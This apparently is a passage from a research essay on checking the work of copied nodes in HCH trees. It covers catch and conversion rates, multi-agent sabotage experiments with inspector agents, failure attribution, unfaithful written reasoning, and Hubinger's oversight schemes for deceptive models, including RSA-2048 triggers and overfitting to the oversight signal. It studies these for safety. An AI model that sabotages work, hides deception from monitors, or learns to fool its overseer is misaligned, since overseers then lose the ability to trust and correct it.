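|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 15% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% | 5.4% |

Two readings are still worthwhile, because they reduce the share of trees with an undetected corruption from 67 per cent to about 6 per cent. Further readings help very little. In cousin_it's tree of 1.1 billion nodes, the same rates give about 111,000 corrupt nodes. Two readings would miss 6,600 of them, and 5,600 would remain undetected after any number of readings.

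A different person can catch corrupt transcripts that deceive every copy of Hugh. Suppose Hugh and a colleague are each blind to 5 per cent of corrupt transcripts, and a fifth of the ones that deceive him also deceive her. Four readings by copies of Hugh miss 5 per cent, but if copies of the colleague do two of the four, they miss about 1.1 per cent. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, someone suggested that each node could be a team, for example Wentworth, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Dai, and that different levels could use different people. This would lose some of the common purpose that Dai saw as an important difference between HCH and ordinary organisations, though a well-chosen team might not lose much.

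The nodes being inspected can also affect how much inspectors catch. Wentworth expected that when an experiment contradicted a prediction and someone tried to trace the mistake, people would tend to reflexively blame sub-questions elsewhere in the tree. Those who succeeded in shifting the blame would have more of their claims survive. The assumed 90 per cent catch rate could therefore fall as the tree ran, even if the inspectors stayed equally careful.

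### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Inspectors also flag some healthy transcripts. If they flag 1 per cent of them, a single reading of the whole tree flags about 111 healthy transcripts and, on average, one corrupt one. Because healthy transcripts are so much more common, less than 1 per cent of the flags are genuine, even though the inspector judges about 99 per cent of transcripts correctly.

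Requiring inspectors to agree would help a great deal if their mistakes were independent.

| Rule for flagging a transcript | Corrupt transcripts caught | Healthy transcripts flagged per tree |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 90% | 111 |
| Two readings, either can flag | 99% | 221 |
| Two readings, both must flag | 81% | 1.1 |
| Three readings, majority decides | 97% | 3.3 |

The majority vote, which Christiano's filter also uses, looks by far the best. But it gives no protection when every copy of Hugh makes the same mistake, and they may all be alarmed by a harmless but odd passage or reassured by a well-made deception.

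The effect of a false alarm depends on what the system does next. In Christiano's filter, a flagged subtree's answer doesn't reach its parent. An answer from the bottom level has to get past four filters, so with one reading at each filter, about 4 per cent of the healthy answers would never contribute to the top node's conclusion. With independent majority votes, about 0.1 per cent would be lost. A false alarm at level 2 would discard the work of 1,111 nodes.

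Alternatively, a flag could trigger a more thorough inspection. Sending 112 flagged transcripts to full-size trees would take about 1.2 million node-tasks, roughly a hundredth of the number needed to inspect every transcript that way. After a majority vote, only four or five transcripts would need a full tree, which would take about 49,000 node-tasks. This arrangement can't catch anything that the initial readers failed to flag.

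### Inspectors who believe what they read

Reading a corrupt node's transcript can also corrupt the reader. Suppose that 30 per cent of the time, the reader starts to serve that node's aim. If all four ancestors of a corrupt bottom-level node read its transcript, an average of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 of them would be corrupted, which is more than the one corrupt node that inspection was meant to find. If only the parent reads it, the average is 0.3.

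The average of 1.2 converted readers does not show how copies are likely to behave. If the four readers react independently, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one is converted, but usually someone remains to object. If they all react alike, there is a 70 per cent chance that none is converted and a 30 per cent chance that all four are. The average is the same, but when all four are converted, every node between the corrupt transcript and the final answer is corrupt.

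Reading the whole subtree also exposes the top node directly to messages from the bottom. In an answer-only tree, such a message must first persuade the three nodes in between. If each of the four nodes has an independent 30 per cent chance of being persuaded, the message has a 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent, chance of persuading them all. If the top node opens the transcript herself, the chance that it persuades her is 30 per cent. The layers in between protect her only to the extent that the copies react differently, because if they all react alike, the chance is 30 per cent either way.

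The assumed rates, that a reader reports 90 per cent of corrupt transcripts and is persuaded by 30 per cent, can both hold only if she sometimes reports a passage and believes it anyway. The bridge inspector, for example, might have noted that the warning was off the subject and still rushed to tell the town. But if readers never report a transcript that persuades them, one reading catches at most 70 per cent of corrupt transcripts, and two independent readings miss at least 9 per cent.

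Conversion matters more when inspectors inspect one another, because a node has a limited number of ancestors but there can always be another layer of inspectors. If two inspectors read every transcript, including those of other inspectors, each corrupt transcript converts 0.6 of them on average. Those conversions lead to 0.36 more, and so on, for a total of 1.5. With three readers per transcript, the total is 9. With four, it grows without limit, because each layer contains 1.2 times as many new conversions as the last.

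Adding a third reader therefore seems not to be worthwhile. She reduces the share of missed corruptions by less than one percentage point but raises the eventual number of converted inspectors sixfold. Making reading safer would be better. If reading in pieces, as in meta-execution, reduced the conversion rate to 3 per cent, using four readers would lead to only 0.12 converted inspectors per step on average.

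### Should most of the tree do inspection?

Another proposal, in a comment on Wentworth's post, was to spend 90 or even 99 per cent of the work on designing incentives, watching and interpreting what nodes do, and training them to reason better, rather than on the question itself. Human projects usually can't do this, because it multiplies the money, capable people and time they need. In HCH, people can be copied and run faster, and the commenter hoped that training would eventually remove redundant supervision.

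In the example tree, spending 90 per cent of the work on inspection leaves 1,111 nodes for the question, as many as in a tree with one fewer level. Spending 99 per cent leaves 111, the size of a tree with two fewer levels. This loss seems small when measured in rounds of iterated amplification, because each round adds a level and one or two more might make up the difference.

It is harder to say how to use the extra work. Devoting 99 per cent of the work to supervision provides 99 supervisory tasks for each ordinary one. If copies of Hugh used all of them to reread transcripts, the readings after the second would add almost nothing. Training the copies looks more useful. If it halved the share of corruptions that deceive every copy, two readings would miss about 3.5 per cent of corruptions, less than untrained copies would miss in any number of readings.

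Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was more hopeful than Wentworth, pointed out that this kind of preparation takes unusually little effort in a tree of copies. The same model fills every position, so people need to work out a sophisticated way of cooperating only once. A forty-hour course for 11,111 different employees would take about 444,000 hours, but Hugh could take it once before anyone copied him. Wentworth accepted this argument and added that if it was what made HCH better than existing institutions, it should be central to the proposals, and testing it on humans should be a high priority.

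He was less impressed by the 90 per cent proposal. He replied that HCH would have to do the extra work itself, and that designing incentives, surveillance and training seemed "about-as-difficult as the alignment problem itself, if not more so". This is close to Ought's bootstrapping worry. His objection seems too strong for simple checks, such as whether a reply answers the question or which node ran the largest search, but about right for the 5 per cent of corruptions that deceive every copy, because finding them requires judgment that the copies lack.

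The commenter answered by separating two models. One imitates the human and stays unchanged, so that training doesn't damage its values. The other imitates whole groups, and researchers can train it for specialised work, including inspection, on material the human couldn't safely handle. These specialists would write readable reference texts, which the human would assess and use to design better groups. Unlike copies of Hugh, the specialists might have different blind spots from his. But he would still have to judge texts written by systems that had seen things he had not, and a misleading text could affect every group he designed with it.

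### Whether caution costs only a constant

In a separate discussion with Wentworth, Joe Collman said he thought a tree of cautious people could spend more than 99 per cent of its time on robustness. He compared this to science, where parallel teams criticise one another and fail more often than they succeed. Such caution would make HCH inefficient, but HCH was never meant to be efficient. He argued that, in a trained approximation, the caution needs to multiply the human's training time only by a constant.

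Training greatly reduces the work that inspectors add to the example tree. Suppose every node, including each inspector, consults 990 inspectors in addition to its ten ordinary children. With 1,000 children per node, a tree with four levels below the top has about a trillion nodes, 90 million times as many as before. In iterated amplification, a trained model replaces the tree beneath each child. A person demonstrating how to answer a question then consults 1,000 models instead of 10, which is a hundred times as much work however many rounds of training came before.

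Taking a hundred times as long could still determine whether anyone uses the method. If a demonstration normally takes fifteen minutes, the cautious version takes 25 hours, and a competitor who skips the inspections can train on a hundred times as many examples for the same money. Collman thought it plausible that the necessary caution would make training uncompetitive. He was also less confident about iterated amplification than about HCH, because it lacked the resources for such elaborate structures.

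Wentworth objected that no amount of extra labour solves the problem. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud probably can't tell who is qualified to choose the expert either, and the same difficulty recurs at every step up. Collman replied that the reason for putting people in a tree is that nobody can list in advance everything they must do right. He was "pretty confident" that a hand-picked team with its own HCH would find the necessary precautions within a couple of weeks, and doubted that anyone could honestly claim more than that.

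They came closest to the source of their disagreement when Wentworth asked how anyone would know if the team had failed. An observer watching the tree can't tell which questions it has overlooked without already knowing them. The detection figures support him. For every 100 corrupt transcripts, successive readings by copies with the 5 per cent blind spot find 85.5, then 8.6, then 0.9. Copies without a blind spot would find 90, then 9, then 0.9. Each reading finds a tenth as many as the one before in both cases, so both records look as if almost no corrupt transcripts are left, even though about five remain when the copies have the blind spot.

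Someone outside the tree could plant corrupt transcripts and count how many get past every copy. If 50 out of 1,000 went undetected through ten readings, the blind spot would be obvious. This test would be a better use of supervisory work than an eleventh reading, although it would cover only the kinds of corruption someone knew how to plant.

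## Experiments in which language models check and correct one another's work

No published experiment appears to have tested an HCH tree whose nodes inspect and edit one another's transcripts. The closest evidence comes from small groups of language-model agents, which are models given roles, tools and one another's messages. The agents in a group usually run on the same model, so they may share blind spots, as copies of one person would.

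In some of these experiments, the agents make accidental errors. In others, researchers tell an agent to sabotage the work or plant mistakes in what it writes. Hardly any involve the danger that worried Wentworth, a message that spreads because it persuades its readers.

### People repairing a model's steps

Ought tried a version in which people inspected the work. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) divided questions about scientific papers among several calls to a language model and recorded every call. When the final answer was wrong, a developer searched the record for the step that had failed. One program, which described the placebo used in a clinical trial, had to find the right passage in the paper and then answer from it, so the developer could see whether it had picked the wrong passage or misread the right one. The developer then changed the faulty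 step, for example by dividing it further, and ran the program again.

On papers held back for testing, accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent on questions about placebos and from 53 to 70 per cent on whether participants had kept to their treatment. It rose from 38 to 69 per cent on questions about language-processing research. The errors were all accidental, and the developer always had the correct answers, so she knew which records to open, which an inspector in HCH would have to work out for herself. The developer's repairs also changed the program for every later question, whereas an edit in Ought's persistent tree corrects a single transcript.

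### One faulty agent in a group

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests how well groups of language models check work that contains deliberate errors. The researchers gave each group one faulty member and measured how much worse the group did. They used six existing systems with three kinds of structure. In a chain, work passes one way, for instance from an analyst to a programmer to a tester. In a flat group, members discuss the work with one another. In a hierarchical group, some members discuss it and another, such as the judge of a debate, decides.

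The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. They worked on 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous Chinese sentences to translate, and 80 comparisons of two chatbots' replies.

The researchers corrupted the faulty agent in two ways. The first method rewrote its instructions to make it sabotage the work with subtle errors. The second left the agent honest but replaced some of the lines it wrote, normally a fifth of each message, with incorrect ones. The other agents were not told that anything was wrong.

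Scores fell by an average of 23.7 points out of 100 in chains, 10.5 in flat groups and 5.5 in hierarchical ones, across models, tasks and methods of corruption. Huang and colleagues found the same order when they tried sabotage with another model, Llama-3.1-70B.

The hierarchical groups don't work like HCH, so their good results may not carry over to it. Huang and colleagues thought these groups did well because an agent at the top sees several versions of the answer to one question, whereas a parent in HCH normally gets one answer to each of several questions. Information from a node at the bottom of HCH reaches the top through a series of one-way reports, which looks more like the chain. The experiments also included only two systems for each structure, with different prompts, and one of the chains and one of the flat groups did only programming.

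The damage depended partly on whether anything could check the work. One of the chains, Self-collaboration, ran its code through a compiler, a program that rejects code with faulty syntax. Planted syntax errors reduced its score only from 76.2 to 75.6, while planted errors of meaning, such as a loop that starts at the wrong number, reduced it to 40.9. This fits Ought's impression from the Relay experiments that tests help because nobody has to trust the person who did the work.

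Errors also did more harm when they were spread thinly. The six systems scored 47.5 on average when 60 per cent of the faulty agent's messages contained mistakes in a fifth of their lines, and 53.8 when only 20 per cent of its messages contained mistakes, but in 60 per cent of their lines. The expected share of bad lines is 12 per cent in both cases. Huang and colleagues suggested that other agents notice a message full of mistakes and ask for a correction. Thinly spread errors are also hard to notice for an inspector who reads transcripts one at a time, as with the large search divided among two thousand nodes.

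### The Inspector

Huang and colleagues then added an agent called the Inspector, which reads each message and the conversation so far before the recipient does, and either approves or rewrites the message. They also tried a method called the Challenger, which adds no extra agent. The ordinary agents check whatever they receive for deliberate errors before doing their own work. The table gives the percentage of programming problems that Self-collaboration, with three agents running on GPT-3.5, solved under each arrangement.

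| Condition | No check | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| One agent told to sabotage the work | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Mistakes planted in one agent's messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Sabotage reduced the number of solved problems from 125 to 71, and the Inspector raised it to 122. Planted mistakes reduced it to 67, and the Inspector raised it to 111, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. When no agent was faulty, the Inspector made almost no difference, so its false alarms did little harm. After a false alarm, the Inspector replaces a message with one that may be just as good, whereas Christiano's filter discards the answer.

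This is fairly strong evidence that an inspector who can rewrite messages can improve a group's answers, at least in programming. But some of the improvement may come from warning the agents rather than from inspecting messages. The Inspector is told that vicious agents may be taking part, and the Challenger is told that one is. Agents in the unprotected groups had no such warning. The Challenger recovered most of the loss without any extra reader, which suggests that suspicion alone helped considerably.

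The Inspector's job was also much easier than an inspector's would be in HCH. There were only three agents, so it could follow the whole conversation. It caught errors before any agent used them, so nothing needed to be recomputed. And it was never corrupt itself, although it could rewrite everything the agents said to one another.

Corrupting an agent that gives instructions did somewhat more harm than corrupting one that follows them. In a software team of five, sabotage by the programmer reduced the score to 26.8, and sabotage by the product manager to 22.0. In a two-agent group, the score was 29.3 when the assistant was faulty and 25.3 when the agent directing it was. These gaps amount to seven or eight problems out of 164, so they may not mean much. Still, an agent whose role is to follow instructions has little reason to object to bad ones. An inspector who looks only at the nodes below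 her would miss corruption that started above.

Planted mistakes occasionally helped. In one case, an agent spotted a planted error in a program that already contained an unnoticed one. The agent asked for a correction, and the rewrite fixed both errors.

The study also has a small example of persuasive content. A function meant to report whether a bank balance ever fell below zero returned "False" instead of "True". An agent reading the code pointed out the bug, but when the same line carried the comment "Corrected the bug", the agent replied that the code now looked good. A false comment is much weaker than an argument that takes over a subtree, but comments of this kind misled all six systems even though the faulty line was in their input.

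### Tracing a failure to its source

The Inspector dealt with messages as they arrived, whereas the bridge inspector started with a bad answer and traced it back through four transcripts. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could similarly trace a failure to its source. They collected 184 logs in which groups of agents had failed to answer real-world questions, many of which involved searching the web. Nobody had planted the errors. The collection, Who&When, contains 126 logs of at most ten steps from teams assembled by a program, and 58 logs of five to 130 steps from a hand-built system called Magentic-One.

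The model had to name the agent responsible and the decisive step. Write Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. Let τ be the failed run, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step t. The decisive step is then

t\* = min{t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0},

the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the task. In the multiplication example, that is the grandchild's reply of 7,200.

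Three experts judged what would have happened with a correction, but nobody re-ran the logs with one. The judging took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes a log, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their judgments.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the mistake in each log in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The next table gives the percentage of logs in which each method identified the exact step containing the mistake without access to the correct answer to the original question. It also includes some later results on the same logs from studies discussed below.

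| Method | Model | Short logs | Longer logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Always the first step (short logs) or the last (longer logs) | None | 15.9 | 12 |
| Whole log at once | GPT-4o | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | GPT-4o | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | GPT-4o | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| Whole log at once | Claude Opus 5 | 46.4 | 22.4 |
| One step at a time | Claude Opus 5 | 42.4 | 25.9 |
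| Graph of influences | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2 | 29.3 |
| Tracing how errors spread | GPT-4o | 50.0 | 32.8 |

On the short logs, GPT-4o did worse than random guessing at finding the decisive step with all three methods. It was better at naming the responsible agent, which it got right just over half the time when it read the whole log. Giving it the correct answer to the task raised its best score for finding the step to 25.5% on the short logs, but helped little on the longer ones. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

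More reading helped somewhat. Reading a longer log one step at a time used about 88,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), compared with 17,000 for reading it all at once. A combined method first used the whole log to pick an agent and then examined that agent's steps. It used 149,000 tokens and found the right step in 12 per cent of the longer logs, averaging the results with and without the correct answer.

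Later models are far better at this. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave the short logs to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which found the right step in 46.4 per cent of them by reading alone. They then had the model start by turning each log into a diagram that shows what each stage of the work received and produced, with an arrow wherever a later stage took something faulty from an earlier one. The model starts at a suspicious stage and follows the arrows backwards, moving the blame to an earlier stage only after checking in the original log that the error was already there. This method, which is close to how the bridge inspector worked, raised the score to 55.2 per cent, or 11 more logs out of 125.

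Simple layout changes mattered more for weaker models. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 20.6 to 48.4 per cent, while Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points. So an inspector may fail because of how the transcript is arranged rather than because information is missing from it.

The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) got the best result on the longer logs, using the old GPT-4o. The model started where the failure became visible and traced back the information that led there. It then marked where an error entered, where later steps passed it on or changed it, and where it was corrected. A separate search looked for loops in which agents kept trying the same thing without progress. Finally, the model judged whether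 repairing each of up to four suspicious steps would have saved the task.

Most of the gain on the longer logs came from tracing how errors spread. Without this tracing, Liao and colleagues' method found the right step in one of the 58 logs, compared with about 19 for the full method. The method that uses a graph of influences found it in 17, so the difference is too small to show which method is better.

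Even the best method picked out the wrong step in two-thirds of the longer logs. An inspector in HCH who chose which step to rewrite with that accuracy would usually choose the wrong one. She would also start with less information, because the model is told that each log in Who&When is a failure, while in HCH somebody first has to notice that an answer is bad.

### When there is no single culprit

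Some of the misses may not be mistakes. *DoVer* (2025) re-annotated the Who&When logs and checked for cases in which the agents had made several attempts and more than one step could reasonably be blamed.

Which agent is to blame for a failure also depends on what each agent was supposed to do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, used a different rule from Zhang and colleagues for their own collection of failures. If a later agent was supposed to catch an error and missed it, they blamed that agent, because the task could still have succeeded until then. Under this rule, the inspectors in a well-inspected tree would be blamed for most of its failures. That is reasonable for someone deciding which part of the system to improve, but someone tracing a malign message still needs to find the earlier step where it originated.

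Other failures involve no wrong step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. They replayed 596 failed runs by a small model to find the action that had made the goal unreachable. Only 66 runs contained such an action. In the rest, the agent stopped, usually with a polite message, while it could still have finished the job.

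The usual convention labels the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step. This affects scoring as well as diagnosis, because a rule that always names the last step can score very well without reading the log. On one set of shop runs, it was right 96 per cent of the time. Naagarajan and Streif therefore argue that researchers should report how much a method improves on the best such rule. The early GPT-4o results on the short logs were barely better than always naming the first step, and some were worse, but the 2026 results are much better than that rule.

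Omissions are awkward for an inspector to fix by editing. In the drug-trial example, nobody asked where the evidence came from. The inspector can add that question, but the child nodes' transcripts contain no wrong sentence for her to correct.

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by planting the errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger collection, Who&When Pro, built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping only the runs that then fail. The cause of failure is therefore known for all 12,326 logs. In *DeFA* (2026), three models that read the text logs one step at a time found the exact step of the error in 66 to 72 per cent of them, but identified the kind of error in only 24 to 28 per cent. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the logs of agents working alone because models already find almost all of the planted errors in them.

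These scores are higher than the ones on Who&When, though the models and logs differ. One likely reason is that an error inserted from outside looks out of place in a run that was going well. If so, testing inspectors by planting corrupt transcripts in a tree would overestimate what they catch, especially for Steiner's shared framings, which look natural to everyone.

### Seeing what an agent read as well as what it wrote

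Testing whether transcripts help requires comparing readers who have them with readers who don't. Chen and colleagues came closest to this. They collected 220 failures from three agent systems, with accidental errors as in Who&When, but kept much fuller records. Each record includes what an agent received and wrote at every step, a description of the system, and each agent's instructions. Their best reader that used only the records was an agent that could search them and open the parts it chose. They also tested it with some of the material removed.

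| What the reader had | Right agent named | Right step named |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task, agents or system | 57% | 23% |
| No record of what each agent received | 56% | 19% |
| Neither, leaving only what the agents wrote | 54% | 17% |

The full record nearly doubled the share of failures in which the reader found the right step. Most of that gain depended on seeing what each agent had received. This suggests that not keeping a recoverable record of which pointers a node had opened was a serious omission in Patchwork.

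The comparison still understates how much an answer-only tree hides, because even the reader with the least information saw what every agent wrote at every step. Nobody seems to have tested a reader that saw only what the top node would see.

Chen and colleagues also let the reader change a suspicious step and run the system again from that point, which is the closest of these tests to an edit followed by recomputation. When readers had the correct final answer, this raised the share of correctly named steps from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, a difference of about seven failures. Without the answer, the share rose only from 26.1 to 27.6 per cent.

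The modest gain is a little surprising, since re-running should settle whether a step mattered. But the reader could only test steps it already suspected, and a second run may differ from the first by chance, because language models don't always respond to the same text in the same way. Copies of Hugh in the idealised tree would always give the same response to the same text, so an inspector there could learn more from a single re-run.

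### Whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

Re-running can establish that a step affected the outcome, but not that an agent took the step for the reasons it wrote down. To test that, a researcher can plant an influence and see whether the written reasoning mentions it. Suppose she adds a hint to a multiple-choice question saying that a professor thinks the answer is C. If a model then switches from B to C, and its explanation discusses only the subject of the question, the explanation has left out what changed the answer. Several research groups have reported that models' explanations can be unfaithful, meaning they don't reflect what produced the answer.

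An inspector who reads such a transcript will find a reasonable argument for C and approve it. With fuller records, she could see that the question contained the hint and try the question without it. Those records would not help her detect an influence that came from the model's training and appears nowhere in the text.

Naagarajan and Streif's study of customer-service agents offers some evidence on the related question of whether a transcript shows that something went wrong. They compared methods for telling 596 failed runs from 64 successful ones, scoring each method by how often it ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

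A method that compared the agents' wording with that of successful runs scored 55 per cent, while counting the steps scored 72 per cent. A language model that read each run and judged whether it had succeeded labelled 99 per cent of them failures, and its degree of confidence predicted the outcome no better than guessing. The best single method scored 79 per cent. It used the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, rather than the text itself. It recorded them just before each action and measured how far they were from those in successful runs.

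The internal measurements had less of an advantage when the researchers looked only at failures in which no tool had reported an error. They scored 62 per cent, compared with 58 for the wording. Neither score is high enough to rely on, and with only 73 failures and 62 successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The wording was also an unreliable guide. The monitor scored 81 per cent in an earlier set of runs, where GPT-4o played the customer, but only 55 per cent when a smaller open model took that role, although the agent under inspection was the same. The monitor had been relying partly on the customer's half of the conversation. An inspector in a tree could make a similar mistake if a transcript's tone came from the question its author received.

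The transcripts may still have contained the necessary information. The judge was a moderate-sized model with a single prompt, and the Who&When results show how much better a newer model can do. Success also depended on the final state of a database, which the closing message might not reveal. An inspector with access to the database would have had a much easier task than one who had to infer its state from the conversation.

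Even the internal measurements would produce mostly false alarms if failures were rare. If one run in a hundred failed and the threshold flagged one successful run in ten, only 6 per cent of the alarms would be genuine. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs a person should read first. That person would still be reading what the agent wrote, and training agents to satisfy such a reader can make their transcripts less candid.

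## From inspecting transcripts to inspecting trained models

An inspector can measure a model's internal activations without relying on what the model writes. In iterated amplification, she may have little else to examine, because a model that has learned to imitate a subtree can reply without writing the notes that the people in the subtree would have written.

In the multiplication example, the second child found 351 × 19 by subtracting 351 from 7,020. A model that has learned from many such replies also answers "351 × 19?" with 6,669. It calculates this from the question and its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, of which a large model has billions. No step in this calculation has to correspond to the subtraction. Training compares the model's replies with the humans', so it favours any internal process that gives the right replies to the training questions, whether or not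 a person ever reasoned that way.

An inspector can examine a trained model more completely than a person's notes, which leave things out. She can read every weight, and she can ask the model the same question a thousand times, changing one word each time. But she can't understand the weights just by reading them. Transparency tools, also called interpretability tools, are meant to help with this, for example by listing the concepts that seem to be active while the model processes a question.

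Faults are also harder to locate in a trained model. The false warning about the bridge entered the tree in one transcript, and the inspector corrected it there. A trained model may instead tend to pass on any alarming claim, and its past replies won't reveal this if no such claim has come up. Because the same weights produce every reply, removing the tendency may also alter replies about surfacing costs, and no system marks which replies have become stale.

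### Oversight between rounds of training

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes two schemes in which a human inspects the model that replaces the tree, with help from copies of that model. He separates two questions about any such scheme. Outer alignment concerns whether the training objective is a good one. For a model trained to imitate HCH, that depends on whether HCH is trustworthy. Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that tries to meet the objective. A deceptive model would not be inner aligned. It would imitate HCH during training so that its developers did not change it, then pursue some other aim once they relied on it.

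His simpler scheme is imitative amplification with intermittent oversight. Let Amp(M) stand for a human who answers questions with access to a model M.

1. The developers train a new model M to imitate Amp(M₀), where M₀ is the current model, by reducing the average distance between M(Q) and Amp(M₀)(Q) over many questions Q.
2. Before M becomes the human's new assistant, she examines it with a model's help. She uses transparency tools, and inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, to look for deception or anything catastrophic.
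3. If M passes, the next round begins. If it fails, the developers try to fix the problem or look for another approach.

The objective in step 1 is pure imitation, and the inspection adds nothing to it. The inspector only decides whether training may continue.

The overseer has to catch deception as soon as it starts, since a model that is already deceptive might hide the signs. Hubinger noted that she is always at least as strong as the models M has learned to imitate, because she has them to help her. But M may become stronger than them if it finds a much more compact way to do what they do, and it has to find one for the method to be practical. Even a stronger overseer could lose if hiding deception is easier than finding it, which probably depends on her tools.

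Hubinger therefore suggested that the overseer check whether the model is myopic, which would be easier to verify. A myopic model, in his sense, chooses its reply by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what HCH would say, rather than for its consequences. If the overseer could confirm that M never weighs the consequences of its replies, she could rule out deception without recognising any particular deceptive plan. Christiano had applied the same check, for what he called a consequentialist, to a tree rather than to a model's weights.

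Models might never pass the check, because training may not produce any that are transparent enough for anyone to approve. Discarding the models that fail is also a form of selection. Suppose nine training runs in ten produce a bad model, and the inspector catches 90 per cent of the bad models and approves every good one. Out of 100 runs, she approves ten good models and nine bad ones, so almost half of the models that pass are bad. If only one run in ten produced a bad model, about 1 per cent of those that pass would be bad.

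### Training on the inspector's verdict

In the other scheme, imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training, the inspector's verdict becomes part of the objective. Training then reduces

D(M, Amp(M₀)) + λP,

where D is the distance from the human's answers, P is the amplified overseer's estimate of the probability that M will do something catastrophic, and λ sets how heavily the estimate counts. The overseer is the same, but her opinion now shapes the model throughout training.

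Hubinger hoped that this would steer the model away from deception before any appeared, so that nobody would have to catch it afterwards. It would take more of the overseer's time, but models would be more likely to pass, because training rewards passing. That reward is also the weak point, because the objective includes the overseer's estimate of the danger rather than the actual danger. Some invented figures, with λ set to 1, show this.

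| Model | Distance from the human's answers | True chance of catastrophe | Overseer's estimate | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, and easy to read | 0.100 | 5% | 5% | 0.150 |
| Safe, and easy to read | 0.120 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.121 |
| Dangerous, and hard to read | 0.100 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.101 |

Training favors the safe model over the first dangerous one, as it should, but favors the obscure dangerous model over both. Hubinger called this danger overfitting to the oversight signal. Intermittent oversight doesn't give the obscure model this advantage while the weights are changing, though the model would still pass the inspection at the end. Whether the danger outweighs the benefit depends on how easily training can find obscure models, which Hubinger left open.

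### Describing a situation nobody can create

Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model behaves badly and trains it to behave better on them. It can't deal with inputs that nobody can construct. Christiano's example was a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. No tester can supply the factors, but somebody may publish them one day, and the model could then use them as a signal that testing is over. A date that doesn't occur in the training data could also trigger the misbehaviour.

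Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, developed Christiano's suggestion for such cases, which is to let the searcher describe a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", without producing an example. The description is called a pseudo-input. The overseer then uses her transparency tools to judge how the model would behave if the described situation occurred.

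What she looks for is unacceptable behaviour, which is narrower than poor behaviour. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting, so a model can meet the standard without being very good at its work. If α is the description, the penalty is

P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour | α),

with both probabilities estimated by Amp(M) for the inputs the model will meet in use. Suppose she gives the factors a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing and thinks the model would then misbehave nine times in ten. The penalty is 0.0009. A far-fetched description, such as "an input that would make any model do harm", gets little weight unless she thinks it likely to come true.

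Hubinger also worked out how far plain testing could go without any of this. If a model has behaved acceptably n times in training, and nothing more is known about its rate of failure, the chance that it fails at least once in m uses is

m / (m + n + 1).

After a million acceptable replies, the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 is about 1 per cent, and in the next million it is 50 per cent. These estimates assume that conditions in use are exactly the same as in training. That assumption fails for a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, because its good record is no evidence of how it will respond to them.

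The overseer in this scheme starts with a high estimate of the risk and should keep it high if she can't tell how part of the model works, so that an unacceptable model doesn't pass merely because she failed to find its fault. Inspectors in the tree, by contrast, mostly approved a transcript unless they saw something wrong. Because the overseer is this strict, the scheme requires a competitive model that can satisfy her, which Hubinger thought was the most critical condition. If no such model exists, or training can't find one, she will reject every model.

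He used ascription universality, Christiano's requirement that the inspector know what the subtree knows, to state what her tools have to achieve. She needs to know more about the model than it knows about itself, but she doesn't need to know more than it does about every subject. In the water-pump example, she could remain ignorant of much of chip design as long as she could see that the model knew the delay would let somebody in.

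| | Transcript inspection in a tree | Intermittent oversight | Relaxed adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspector examines | Questions, notes and replies in ordinary language | Weights, activations and behaviour on test inputs | The same, plus described situations that nobody can create |
| Who inspects | Another node, or a tree of nodes | A human assisted by copies of the model | The same, throughout training |
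| What correction is possible | Block a reply, or rewrite it and redo the work that depends on it | Reject the model, repair it or return to an earlier version | Change the weights continually to lower the estimated risk |
| What people must trust | That the transcript shows what mattered, and that its reader stays healthy | That the tools work, and that inspections come before concealment | The same, and that training doesn't learn to fool the overseer |

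### What Hubinger took from the earlier designs

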